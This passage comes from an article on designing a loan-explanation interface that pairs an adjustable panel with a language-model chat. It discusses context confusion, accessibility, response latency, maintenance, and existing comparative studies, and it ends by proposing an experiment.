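The applicant can now change the loan amount by editing a box, choosing a suggestion or typing a message. Someone who finds one of these options may never notice the others. In the bicycle videos, some viewers didn't realise that the customer could still type once buttons appeared.

The chat can also refer to a different application from the one in the panel. Suppose the applicant sets the loan box to 100,000 and then types, "Why was I refused?" The bank refused the original application, but the panel now shows the edited one. MAESTRO gives its language model the current state of the panel at every turn, which is necessary but may not be enough. The heart-disease team tested 15 requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation. The best model handled 13 correctly, while the one that participants used handled two. When it is unclear which application the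 user means, the system should ask.

A panel that changes by itself is harder to make accessible. Someone using a screen reader won't notice that a bar has moved or changed colour unless the system announces it in text. But more announcements give the user more to listen to, and MAESTRO's extra messages were already a problem in voice mode. Chen and colleagues warn that generated pages may create further barriers for people who use assistive technology. On a phone, the panel and the chat may not fit side by side, so the chart can disappear just when the applicant asks about it.

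Typed questions also take longer than clicks. In the heart-disease tests, the fastest model with published timings took a median of 2.0 seconds, but one reply in ten took more than 4.0 seconds and the slowest took 32.7 seconds. Another model had a median of 3.5 seconds and a maximum of 134.2 seconds. Buttons and headings should therefore run the explanation code directly, so that most of the panel still works when the language model is slow or unavailable.

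The bank also has to maintain both the panel and the chat. Adding an explanation means adding a heading, a description for the language model, a reply template and a set of test questions. Dizon and colleagues reduced this work by having the chat and the website call the same underlying functions, which also prevents the two from calculating different answers. A bank that does this still has to test how the chat interprets requests. The heart-disease team used 343 test turns for 20 functions, and reviewed and corrected the machine-written turns by hand.

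### Comparisons with a well-made panel

Researchers have tested two of the four combinations, at least roughly, against a good panel that explains an AI. He et al. conclude that conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than tabs did, but the ratings for their guided chat, which put buttons inside the conversation, did not differ significantly from those for the tabs. In Kruschel et al.'s small bicycle-rental experiment, an assistant beside the charts had no clear advantage over written answers.

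No such test appears to exist for a chat that operates an explanation panel, or for a panel that the system rearranges or a language model generates. Dizon and colleagues included a group that used only the website, but for editing tasks, and Lee and colleagues compared their adaptive panel with a chat. The developers' pages that outperformed the generated ones answered general requests.

A fair experiment would give every participant the panel from the loan design, including its question headings, adjustable values and a printed version of the correction about income. Half the participants would also get a chat that could operate the panel. Everyone would then answer questions about new applications with the panel and chat closed.
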